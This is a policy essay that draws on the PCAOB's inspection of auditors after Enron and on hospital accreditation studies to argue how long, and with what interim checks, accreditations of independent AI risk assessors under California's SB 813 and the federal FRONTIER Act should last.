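Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. Deloitte carried out Andersen's last peer review and concluded that Andersen's quality control gave reasonable assurance of compliance with professional standards. Andersen announced this result in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. The review did not include the Enron audit, because the programme left audits in litigation to a separate process.

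Enron moved debts and bad investments into partnerships, several run by its own finance chief, and kept the partnerships out of its accounts by treating them as independent. It also recorded gains on deals with partnerships that could pay only if Enron's own shares held their value. Andersen approved the accounts every year. In November 2001 Enron admitted that some of the partnerships should have been included in its accounts, and cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million.

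Carl Bass, a specialist whom Andersen's audit teams consulted on difficult accounting questions, disputed several of Enron's accounting treatments. Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001 after Enron complained. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, a speech of June 2026, Logothetis blames the firm's structure. He says partners and local offices had strong incentives of their own, and the firm did not reliably settle on the right accounting answer. That is a failure of quality control, and Deloitte had reviewed Andersen's quality control and passed it.

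Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as investigators closed in. The Justice Department charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002, clients began to leave, and a jury convicted the firm in June. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm remained.

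### What replaced peer review

In July 2002, weeks after an even larger fraud came to light at the telecoms company WorldCom (another Andersen client), Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Exactly two of the board's five members must be certified public accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority. The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

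A firm must register with the board before it may audit a listed company, but registration does not show that the firm is active. caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 registered firms perform none of the audits that the board oversees. California's registry under AB 1405 may well come to list many inactive firms too. The board does move to remove some firms. PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* (2026) records that in November it sent 97 firms notices of delinquency and impending withdrawal.

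The board also writes the standards for conducting an audit, subject to SEC approval. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years. Fourteen firms were in the yearly group in 2024. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, with a few at random, and concentrate on difficult areas such as revenue. If they find that the audit team didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, they report a "Part I.A" deficiency, which the board publishes without naming the client.

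Criticism of a firm's quality control stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. According to PCAOB's *Looking to the Future*, this is a deliberate incentive, and audit teams also take care because an inspector might open their file.

Finally, the board can fine or bar firms and individuals, but the process is slow. A firm can suspend a penalty by asking the SEC to review it, which PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* criticizes. The board must also keep a case confidential until it ends, so investors may wait years to learn of serious accusations against an auditor.

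### How often inspectors find a bad audit

The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. Some of the 2024 figures for smaller firms are projections that the board's staff made in March 2025, before all the reports were final.

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
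| Eight other firms inspected yearly | 53% | 52% | |
| Firms inspected three-yearly, in a global network | 35% | 26% | |
| Firms inspected three-yearly, others | 67% | 61% | |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | |

The Big Four are inspected every year and do best, but yearly inspection may not be the reason. According to PCAOB figures, the eight smaller firms with yearly inspections did about twice as badly in 2024 as the network firms that inspectors visit every three years. Belonging to a global network, with its shared methods and specialists, seems to matter at least as much as how often a firm is inspected. Inspectors look for risky audits, so none of these rates describes a firm's audits as a whole.

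A deficiency in an audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that unless it lists an audit opinion as incorrect, the accounts may contain no material misstatement. For example, a company's cash balance may be right even if the auditor never checked it with the bank. Based on figures in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of the 312 audits they examined at the six largest firms in 2025. Only one of the 312 led a company to correct its published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The Center represents auditors and so has an interest in stressing this, and some errors may yet surface, but the gap between 39 and one is large.

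The Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the board for 12 years, is sceptical of the improvement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Continuing the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate to between 14% and 17%, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the 2025 drop at one in 14,000. The board also dated the four firms' reports weeks apart, whereas all four had carried the same date a year earlier. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded a friendlier board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

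There is some evidence against the suspicion. In 2025, before the present chairman arrived, acting chairman George Botic said that rates at the largest firms were falling again (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). He couldn't yet say by how much, though, and the size of the fall is what needs explaining. Part of it is probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much because the public sees only the final report, never the inspectors' draft.

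### Did inspection make audits better?

Researchers have looked for comparisons because rates like these can't show what would have happened without the board. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox followed auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients. More than 600 of them left the market after the 2002 act. Those that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken the board's rules, and their peer review and inspection reports were more critical. Their clients' next auditors issued more going-concern warnings. DeFond and Lennox conclude that the prospect of inspection drove out poor auditors.

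That is a plausible benefit of accreditation, and it doesn't depend on teaching anyone to audit well. But accreditation can also leave too few assessors. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the number of registered firms fell by about 21% between 2021 and 2025 and attributes the drop to costs and regulatory demands. Losing 600 weak auditors did little harm when many others remained, but AI has so few assessors that losing even three good ones would hurt.

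Foreign auditors offer a cleaner comparison. Companies from many countries list their shares in New York, and their home auditors must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). For years, however, some governments, including China's, refused to let the board's inspectors in, so whether an auditor could be inspected depended largely on its location. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of managers manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. The comparison is about as close to an experiment as the subject allows,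 although countries that refused inspectors may also differ in other ways.

Around 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at audits of internal controls. DeFond and Lennox's *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) finds that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls where inspectors had reported more deficiencies. Nervous auditors may issue such opinions just to please inspectors, but the extra ones were deserved, since they went to companies whose accounts also turned out to contain errors. Audit fees rose as well, which suggests that the firms did more work.

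### Yearly and three-yearly inspection

Two studies directly compare yearly and three-yearly inspections. *The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* looks only at small and midsize audit firms and finds significantly higher audit quality, and higher fees, among clients of the firms inspected yearly. Those firms audit more than 100 listed companies, so they are bigger and may attract better clients. To account for this, the researchers matched similar clients and also followed firms that moved from three-yearly to yearly inspections, and the result held. But firms that cross the threshold are also growing and may hire better staff, which could raise audit quality too.

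*Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation* reaches a similar conclusion using data on American listed companies between 1999 and 2012. It measures audit quality by discretionary accruals. An accrual is income or a cost that a company records before it receives or pays the cash, and the discretionary part is the amount that a statistical model can't explain from the company's sales and assets. Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers are manipulating reported profits, or only that the business is unusual.

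A three-year cycle might also tempt auditors to relax between inspections. An inspector can open any file from the three-year window, but a recent audit is a more natural choice than one that is two years old. Abbott and Buslepp (2021), in *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process*, reasoned that auditors would therefore work harder in the year of an inspection, and their results for clients of firms inspected every three years support this. If they are right, these auditors could have done better work in the other years but chose not to. Making inspections unpredictable would help as much as making them more frequent, because auditors wouldn't know in which years they could safely do less.

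### Fewer frauds?

These studies count warnings, accruals, fees and corrections rather than the frauds that inspection prevented, which are harder to observe. Even these measures disagree with one another. Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, compared fifteen measures that academics use with confidential results from the board's inspections and audit firms' internal inspections. Only three matched both kinds of inspection: whether a company later corrected its accounts, whether it narrowly avoided reporting a loss, and how much it paid for the audit. Discretionary accruals were not among them, so the studies that depend on accruals deserve less weight.

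In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales use Andersen's collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients suddenly had new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, so a fraud already under way at one of them was much more likely to be exposed than the same fraud elsewhere. From that difference, the researchers infer that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They estimate that roughly 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in a given year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

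The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and it relies on events around 2002, so it can't be used to judge whether the board has reduced fraud since. It does give a rough idea of how much fraud compulsory audits can miss, even with common rules and almost seventy years of practice. It is fair to conclude that inspection has improved auditors' work, but its effect on fraud is unknown.

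### Four firms

The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. A multinational that wants to change auditor often has only one or two real alternatives, because a firm that does certain kinds of consulting for a company can't also audit it. This makes any of the four very hard to remove. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in selling tax shelters. Prosecutors, who had seen Andersen collapse after its indictment, let KPMG pay $456 million and postponed the charge on condition of good conduct.

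A milder penalty is a temporary ban on new clients. In 2004 an SEC judge barred EY from taking on new listed clients for six months because it had gone into business with a company it audited. The ban cost EY money, but its existing clients could keep their auditor. An AI accreditor with only a few IVOs could use a similar penalty well before it considers withdrawing a designation.

The worst breach of the inspection system also involved KPMG. After a run of poor inspection results, the firm hired a member of the board's staff in 2015, who brought confidential information about which audits the inspectors planned to examine. People still at the board leaked further lists over the next two years, and KPMG staff reviewed the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the scheme to the authorities in 2017 and paid $50 million in 2019 to settle with the SEC, which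 also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to training exams.

Unannounced checks depend on keeping secret the list of what will be checked, which is harder when inspectors hope to work for the firms they inspect. The temptation to leak it will be worse in AI, where the same few hundred specialists might move between developers, assessors and government. An agency could at least choose its sample shortly before inspecting and show it to very few people.

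Consulting remains the other long-standing concern. The 2002 act bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, financial computer system design and several other services to the companies they audit. They may still sell these clients some other services, including tax advice, if the client's independent directors approve, and they may sell almost anything to companies they don't audit. EY planned to split its audit and consulting businesses but dropped the plan in 2023 after its partners disagreed over the terms.

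Studies disagree on whether consulting income corrupts audits, although the $27 million Enron paid Andersen for non-audit work suggests that it does. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor, while DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to issue a going-concern warning. A ban on auditors selling these services to audit clients is still sensible, because it costs little and gives auditors one less reason to defer to a client's complaint, as Andersen did. SB 813 has no comparable list of forbidden services.

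### The board in 2026

The PCAOB has survived an attempt to abolish it, but it is now weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated it, and the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced most of the board, removing four of the five members and making Demetrios Logothetis chairman, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Logothetis spent about 40 years at EY, and his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also came from the firm.

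The board's budget has also shrunk, from about $400 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. SEC chair Paul Atkins called the 2026 budget an initial step in returning the board to its core mission (Atkins, 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). For 2027 the board has approved $350 million, subject to SEC consent, which would be a cut of about an eighth in two years (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Board members' pay fell by roughly half. The board was also considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, according to a May *Financial Times* report relayed by Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). In August it announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Enforcement actions had already declined in 2025.

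The larger change may be to inspection itself. Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to review individual audit files mainly to confirm how that system works in practice. The argument has some force, because inspectors now draw conclusions about a whole firm from a few dozen audits that they did not select as a representative sample, and Andersen's problems did lie in its quality control system. Logothetis promises that file reviews will continue and become less predictable.

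Investors are uneasy, Foley (2026) explains in *تغيير يهدد بإخفاء عيوب التدقيق المالي بالولايات المتحدة* (a *Financial Times* column in Arabic translation). The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, thinks inspectors will end up testing how a system looks on paper. A shift from single audits to quality control could also leave investors knowing less because of the secrecy rule. In September the board also dropped a rule that would have made firms with more than 100 listed clients bring in at least one independent person to evaluate their judgements about their own quality control. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that auditors and the US Chamber of Commerce had strongly objected to the rule.

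The investors seem to have the stronger case. Deloitte's peer review of Andersen and TÜV's visits to the implant maker PIP also assessed systems, and both missed the fraud that mattered. Reviewing systems is useful when inspectors read enough files to notice if nobody follows the system, and a board with fewer inspectors will be tempted to read fewer files.

A new administration changed the PCAOB's leadership, budget and methods within about a year, even though the PCAOB has its own statute and source of income. For AI oversight, the FRONTIER Act proposed an Under Secretary who would have had much less protection from such changes.

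### What an AI inspector could not borrow

Auditors and their inspectors work from the same rules, which run to thousands of pages. An inspector can use them to conclude that a company recorded a sale in the wrong quarter and that its auditor should have noticed. Both can also draw on a long history of failures. Companies have recorded sales early, reported inventory that didn't exist and hidden debts in friendly partnerships, and auditors learned from each scandal where to look. When a company corrects its accounts, the public learns that an auditor approved false figures and how far off they were.

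Auditing for catastrophic AI risk lacks the established rules and accumulated experience of financial audit. Bramwell (2026) observes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. Accountancy had existed for generations when Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s.

PCAOB inspectors mainly ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed, and this is the part of their method that would transfer most easily to AI. An inspector can ask it without waiting for a disaster. The twenty-person testing firm's file would have to show who tried to misuse the model and for how long. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time. Financial auditors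 can assume such records exist because the law requires listed companies to keep accurate books. With equivalent records, an AI inspector could establish, for example, that the testers spent two days on a task for which their own protocol allowed ten, although there is no standard yet for judging whether ten days would have been enough.

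## How long should an accreditation last, and is three years right?

In March 2025, Senator McNerney turned SB 813 into an AI bill that would have let California's Attorney General designate an AI assessor for "a renewable period of 3 years", according to the digest that CalMatters reproduces. The designation would then have expired, and an assessor that wanted to continue would have had to apply for a new one.

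Nobody seems to have explained why the term is three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the term in April 2025 without giving a reason, as did the Senate Committee on Appropriations in May. Sen. McNerney's office presented the bill as a way to bring transparency to the industry through independent panels with public, voluntary standards. McNerney's statement in the Judiciary analysis praised experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology", but that doesn't explain the choice of three years. The drafters may have copied a term that many other schemes use.

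The expiry date would still have mattered, because it shifted the burden of proof from the Attorney General to the assessor. During the term, the Attorney General could revoke a designation only on listed grounds, such as a "materially" misleading plan or a "significant" harm from a certified model. The coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute complained that these qualifying words left the Attorney General too little discretion. At the end of the term, the assessor had to show again that its plan would keep risk acceptable. Expiry was therefore the Attorney General's only chance to reject a mediocre assessor without proving a serious failure.

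The chance might not have been worth much, because the bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one assessor, and a sole applicant would have been hard to refuse, however poor its record. The Judiciary Committee also noticed that the bill did not specify how the Attorney General would monitor assessors between applications, apart from reading their yearly reports and their audits of their own independence.

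The bill set no maximum life for the certificates that these assessors would give developers. Each assessor's plan had to specify how long a certificate would last and which technical updates would require a new one. Since a developer's legal protection depended on holding a current certificate, developers would have had good reason to favour assessors that offered long certificates and required new ones for few updates. The Attorney General could have rejected a lax plan but not modified it.

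The three-year term was still in the bill after the amendments of May 2025 but was gone when the bill returned in January 2026. The official digest no longer mentioned it, and a Senate floor analysis available through CalMatters lists no term for the new version and does not discuss the change. In June, the bill required a proposed state commission to review its standards at least once a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but later amendments replaced "at least annually" with "regularly". The enacted law therefore sets no deadline for the state to re-examine an assessor or the criteria it used to approve one.

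### Terms in other schemes

Three years is fairly short for an assessor's approval but ordinary for a certificate. The first table covers approvals of assessors.

| Who holds the approval | Term | Checks during the term |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessors under SB 813, 2025 text | 3 years | Yearly report and self-audit of independence |
| AI assessors under SB 813, as enacted | None set | Yearly report |
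| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | None set | Reports on each developer at least every 6 months |
| Assessors accredited under ISO/IEC 17011 | Up to 5 years | A sample of the scope at least every 2 years |
| US laboratories for workplace equipment | 5 years | Audits by OSHA |
| The FDA's outside reviewers of medical devices | 3 years | Periodic site visits |
| Organisations that accredit US hospitals for Medicare | Up to 6 years | Government inspections of a sample of their hospitals |

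The second covers certificates, which go to the party under assessment.

| Certificate | Term | Checks during the term |
|---|---|---|
| ISO management systems, including ISO/IEC 42001 | 3 years | Audits in the first and second years |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Up to 4 years | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Up to 5 years | New assessment after a substantial modification |
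| US defence cybersecurity (CMMC Level 2) | 3 years | Yearly affirmation by a senior company official |
| US hospital accreditation | Up to 3 years | The next visit comes unannounced |

CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. Hospital accreditation is in the second table despite its name, because the hospital is the one accredited. The equivalent of accrediting an AI assessor is the federal government's approval of the organisations that inspect hospitals, such as the Joint Commission. That approval can last twice as long as a hospital's accreditation.

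The similarity of these terms is weak evidence that three to five years is best, since the people who write such rules tend to borrow from one another. The right term also depends on what a scheme assesses. A laboratory that could measure a power tool's insulation five years ago can very probably still do it.

Almost every scheme in the tables also includes some check before the term ends. A five-year approval with a serious inspection every year may be stricter in practice than a one-year approval that an official renews after reading a form.

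### For and against a long term

A full reassessment is expensive for both sides. The assessor's best people spend weeks answering questions instead of testing models, and the accreditor needs specialists who could earn more elsewhere. Suppose reassessing one firm takes four specialists three weeks. Ten firms would then need 120 specialist-weeks a year under a one-year term and 40 under a three-year term. An agency with no budget for the work, as in California, might do yearly reviews badly or miss the deadline. TRUSTe missed the deadline more than 1,000 times for yearly reviews it had promised.

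Short terms also discourage new assessors from investing. Imagine that the twenty-person testing firm from earlier sections spends $3 million on a secure facility and earns $1 million a year in profit from accredited work, so it breaks even at the end of the third year. With a one-year term, it must pass two renewals before then. If it has a 90% chance of passing each, there is a 19% chance that it loses its accreditation before it breaks even. With a three-year term, it faces no renewal until then. A Big Four firm could easily absorb the risk of a one-year term, so very short terms would tend to leave the market to the largest firms.

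Short terms also expose assessors to political pressure. An official who wants to remove an awkward assessor generally needs grounds to revoke its approval, but might be able to let a short approval lapse by doing nothing. A developer that disliked an assessor's last report would also know when to lobby against renewal. New leadership at the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, changed its methods within about a year, so this is a realistic worry for AI assessors, who will work in a more political field.

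The argument for a short term is that an accreditation describes a firm as it was when the accreditor visited. Since then, its biologists may have left, an investor in an AI developer may have bought a stake in it, or its tests may have stopped working on the newest models. The firm can still issue reports that look just like its earlier ones. The longer the accreditor waits to reassess the firm, the more of those reports it will have to disown.

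A better renewal procedure would answer some of the arguments for a long term. Requiring the agency to give reasons for refusing renewal, with a right of appeal, would protect an assessor from political pressure whatever the length of the term. Grants could cover a small firm's renewal costs. The accreditor's shortage of specialists is harder to solve, and is the best reason not to require a complete reassessment every year.

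### A simple model of the best term

Simple algebra shows how these considerations trade off. Let T be the term in years and C the combined cost of one full renewal to the accreditor and the assessor. A lapse is any change that makes an assessor unfit for its work. Lapses occur at an average rate of r a year, and each does harm worth H for every year it goes undetected. Assume for now that a renewal finds and corrects every lapse, and that nothing else finds or corrects any.

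Renewals cost C/T a year. About rT lapses arise during a term, and since a lapse may begin at any point in the term with equal likelihood, it lasts for T/2 on average before the next renewal. The expected harm over a term is therefore rT × H × T/2. Dividing by T gives the harm per year, so the total yearly cost is:

C/T + rHT/2

A longer term reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + rH/2, equals zero, which gives:

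T = √(2C/(rH))

If a renewal costs $1 million, lapses occur once every two years (r = 0.5) and an undetected lapse causes $4 million of harm a year, the best term is √(2/2), or one year, and the total cost is $2 million a year. A three-year term would cut the cost of renewals to $0.33 million a year but raise the cost of undetected lapses to $3 million a year.

With the same renewal cost, three years is the best term only if rH is about $0.22 million, for example one lapse in ten years that does $2.2 million of harm a year. That figure may be reasonable for a laboratory that measures lead in toys, but it seems low for a firm whose tests are supposed to catch models that could help with a biological attack.

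All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured r or H for AI assessors. The square root makes the best term less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If lapses are four times as common as the accreditor thinks, the best term is half the calculated length rather than a quarter.

The formula also assumes that lapses are rare within a term. At one every two years, a three-year term would have 1.5 on average, and the formula counts the same unfit time twice when lapses overlap. Counting that time only once raises the best term in the example from 12 months to about 15. Three years is still too long, but its cost falls from $3.33 million a year to about $2.26 million.

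The assumption that renewal finds every lapse is more doubtful. An accreditor that doesn't know a test has stopped working will keep approving it, whether renewals come every year or every five years. Shortening the term is a waste of money if the accreditor looks at the same documents each time.

### Three years of new models

For AI assessors, the most common lapse is probably using an out-of-date test. Recent model releases give some idea of how much can change in three years. Suppose a government had accredited an assessor for three years in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Before the accreditation expired, OpenAI released GPT-4o (May 2024), a preview of o1, its first "reasoning" model (September 2024), and GPT-5 (August 2025), along with many smaller updates. Other developers also released models in that time.

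The research group METR measures AI capabilities by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months more recently. Over a three-year term, it would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and about 500-fold at the faster one.

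METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at roughly five minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 32 months later, in November 2025, was almost five hours. That is more than fifty times as long, although the second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from under two hours to more than twenty. Models have improved further since then.

These figures matter for what an assessor has to be able to do, although they don't measure danger (a model that writes software for five hours isn't necessarily any better at designing a pathogen). In early 2023 an accreditor would mainly have checked whether the firm could question a chatbot skilfully. By the end of the term, the firm would have needed to test systems that use tools and work for hours without help, which takes different equipment and some different staff. The accreditor's file from 2023 would have contained almost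 no evidence of whether the firm could do this.

Other parts of the file would have stayed accurate for much longer. If the firm kept its clients' secrets in 2023 and had no shares in a developer, a new model release doesn't change that. So it makes sense to give the parts of an accreditation different terms. An accreditor could approve the firm as an organisation for three years and each named test in its scope for one year, or until a new kind of model makes the test doubtful.

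### What hospital inspections show

Most American hospitals need Medicare payments, and to receive them they must satisfy either an approved private accreditor or state inspectors. Surveyors from the Joint Commission, the largest private accreditor, usually return unannounced 18 to 36 months after their last full visit and stay for most of a week.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, asked whether patients do better during accreditation visits. They studied Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, comparing patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Because the hospitals didn't know the date of the visit, they had little chance to choose easier patients for that week, and the two groups were similar.

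Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during visits. The effect was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93% during visits and 6.41% otherwise.

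It is not clear what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in the complications and safety problems they measured, and the overall difference in mortality was only just statistically significant. The most natural explanation is that people concentrate harder when they know an inspector may be watching. Mortality went back up after the surveyors left, so the staff mostly stopped whatever they had been doing differently.

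A benefit that lasted all year would not appear in this comparison, because it would also lower deaths in the surrounding weeks. The study therefore doesn't show that accreditation is useless between visits, but it does suggest that an inspector who sees a hospital for one week in three years sees it at its best. American auditors who expect an inspection every three years also seem to work harder in the year when the inspectors come.

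A second study, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), looked for a lasting benefit by comparing 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspectors. It used records of more than four million older patients from 2014 to 2017.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
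| Deaths within 30 days, 6 surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only one difference in favour of accredited hospitals, in medical readmissions, met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Patients were slightly happier at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

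State inspectors visited the second group, so the study compares two kinds of oversight and includes no hospitals without any. The hospitals in the two groups also differed in size and location, which statistical adjustment may not fully correct. Still, hospitals pay a good deal for private accreditation, so it is disappointing that the difference was so small.

Neither study compared a three-year term with a shorter or longer one, so they can't show which term is best for hospitals, let alone for AI assessors. They do suggest that when visits are far apart, ordinary performance can differ considerably from performance under inspection. An AI accreditor could reduce that difference by examining finished work. Unlike a hospital, which can't reproduce last month's care for a surveyor, a testing firm can hand over last month's prompts, model outputs and notes, which its staff produced without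 knowing that anyone would read them.

### A long accreditation with frequent checks

In the simple model, the accreditor could find a lapse only at renewal. If it can also make quick checks, it no longer has to choose between a short, expensive cycle and a long, risky one. Suppose a quick check costs $50,000, a twentieth of a full renewal. A second team might repeat one of the firm's recent tests, or the accreditor might confirm that the firm's key experts still work there.

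Some lapses will show up in such a check, and others will be found only in a full reassessment. Applying the same formula separately to each kind, with the other numbers unchanged, gives these results:

| Share of lapses that quick checks can find | Best gap between quick checks | Best term for the accreditation | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No quick checks | 1 year | $2.0 million |
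| Half | About 4 months | About 17 months | $1.7 million |
| Nine-tenths | About 3 months | About 3 years and 2 months | $1.1 million |

On these numbers, a three-year accreditation is about right if quick checks find roughly nine lapses in ten, and much too long if they find half or fewer. The numbers are still invented, but the comparison shows that an accreditor should try to learn what share of lapses its quick checks find.

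The check needed depends on the kind of lapse. An accreditor can learn by phone that a firm's two biologists have left, and can learn from the files whether testers followed their protocol. But finding out that the protocol no longer detects what it was written to detect, which may be the most common lapse in AI, requires a proficiency test on a model with a hidden ability. That test may cost far more than $50,000 unless several firms share it.

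The accreditor should also choose the dates of quick checks at random so that firms can't prepare for them. Random dates cost nothing extra if the average gap between checks stays the same.

### Six-monthly reports and seven-day supplements

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has several parts of this design. An IVO's licence has no expiry date. The IVO decides how often to report on a developer based on how severe the risks are and how they are changing, but it must report at least every six months. Over three years, that is at least six reports on each of the largest developers.

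The bill also has an event trigger. An IVO must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and to the developer, within seven days of determining any of the following:

- its earlier finding that the developer was controlling catastrophic risk adequately is no longer valid;
- the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough;
- something the developer said in its response to an earlier report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

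New information, new capabilities or a material change to a model can lead to such a determination. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that a finding should lapse once the conditions for it no longer hold.

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a model's safeguards are adequate. On 10 April the developer connects the model to a service that orders laboratory supplies. The IVO tests the new arrangement and concludes on 20 April that its March finding no longer holds. It must send its supplement by 27 April. The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to say whether the response is enough. If the supplement arrives on 27 April, the Under Secretary must receive the developer's response and the IVO's opinion of it by 18 May. Without the trigger, the March finding could stand until the beginning of September.

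This sequence has a gap at the start because the seven days run from the IVO's conclusion, not from the change to the model. The bill's section on IVOs entitles them to records and systems on request, but it doesn't require the developer to announce a change without being asked. In the example, an IVO that first heard about the laboratory service in July would still be on time if it reported within a week of reaching its conclusion.

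Other parts of the bill only partly close that gap. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or one with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of the model's internal parameters, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Further training that weakens a model's refusals might not count, depending on the Under Secretary's criteria. For models used only in-house, the developer would send a summary of the risks about every three months, but to the Under Secretary rather than the IVO. Requiring developers to notify the IVO before any material change would be a considerable improvement.

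The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including after a safety incident or a substantial modification. Changes that the IVO missed can therefore still be assessed, if the government hears of them.

These deadlines all apply to the developer, and the bill sets no schedule for rechecking the IVO. An applicant for a licence must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in AI, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete, as Virginia's bill would also have required. But an official would first have to notice that the methods were obsolete, and the IVO is unlikely to mention it in its own reports. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry, but this would not test whether they can find problems.

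Fathom praises the bill for letting IVOs improve their methods and for letting the government revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". This principle is sensible when real-world results show whether an assessor's work is good. AI catastrophes are too rare to show this, so an IVO with useless tests could keep its licence for many years. An open-ended licence is therefore harder to defend for AI than for almost any other kind of assessment, unless the government produces its own evidence by planting faults and repeating tests.

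Representative Trahan's revised version may change these intervals. Whatever it says about developers, Congress should add a schedule for the IVOs. A reasonable schedule would require each IVO to have its methods tested at least once a year, and rechecked if it misses a serious problem or loses key staff. Each licence would end after three years unless the Under Secretary renewed it. California's agency could come close to this under SB 813 by writing rules that suspend any IVO that refuses or fails a yearly test.

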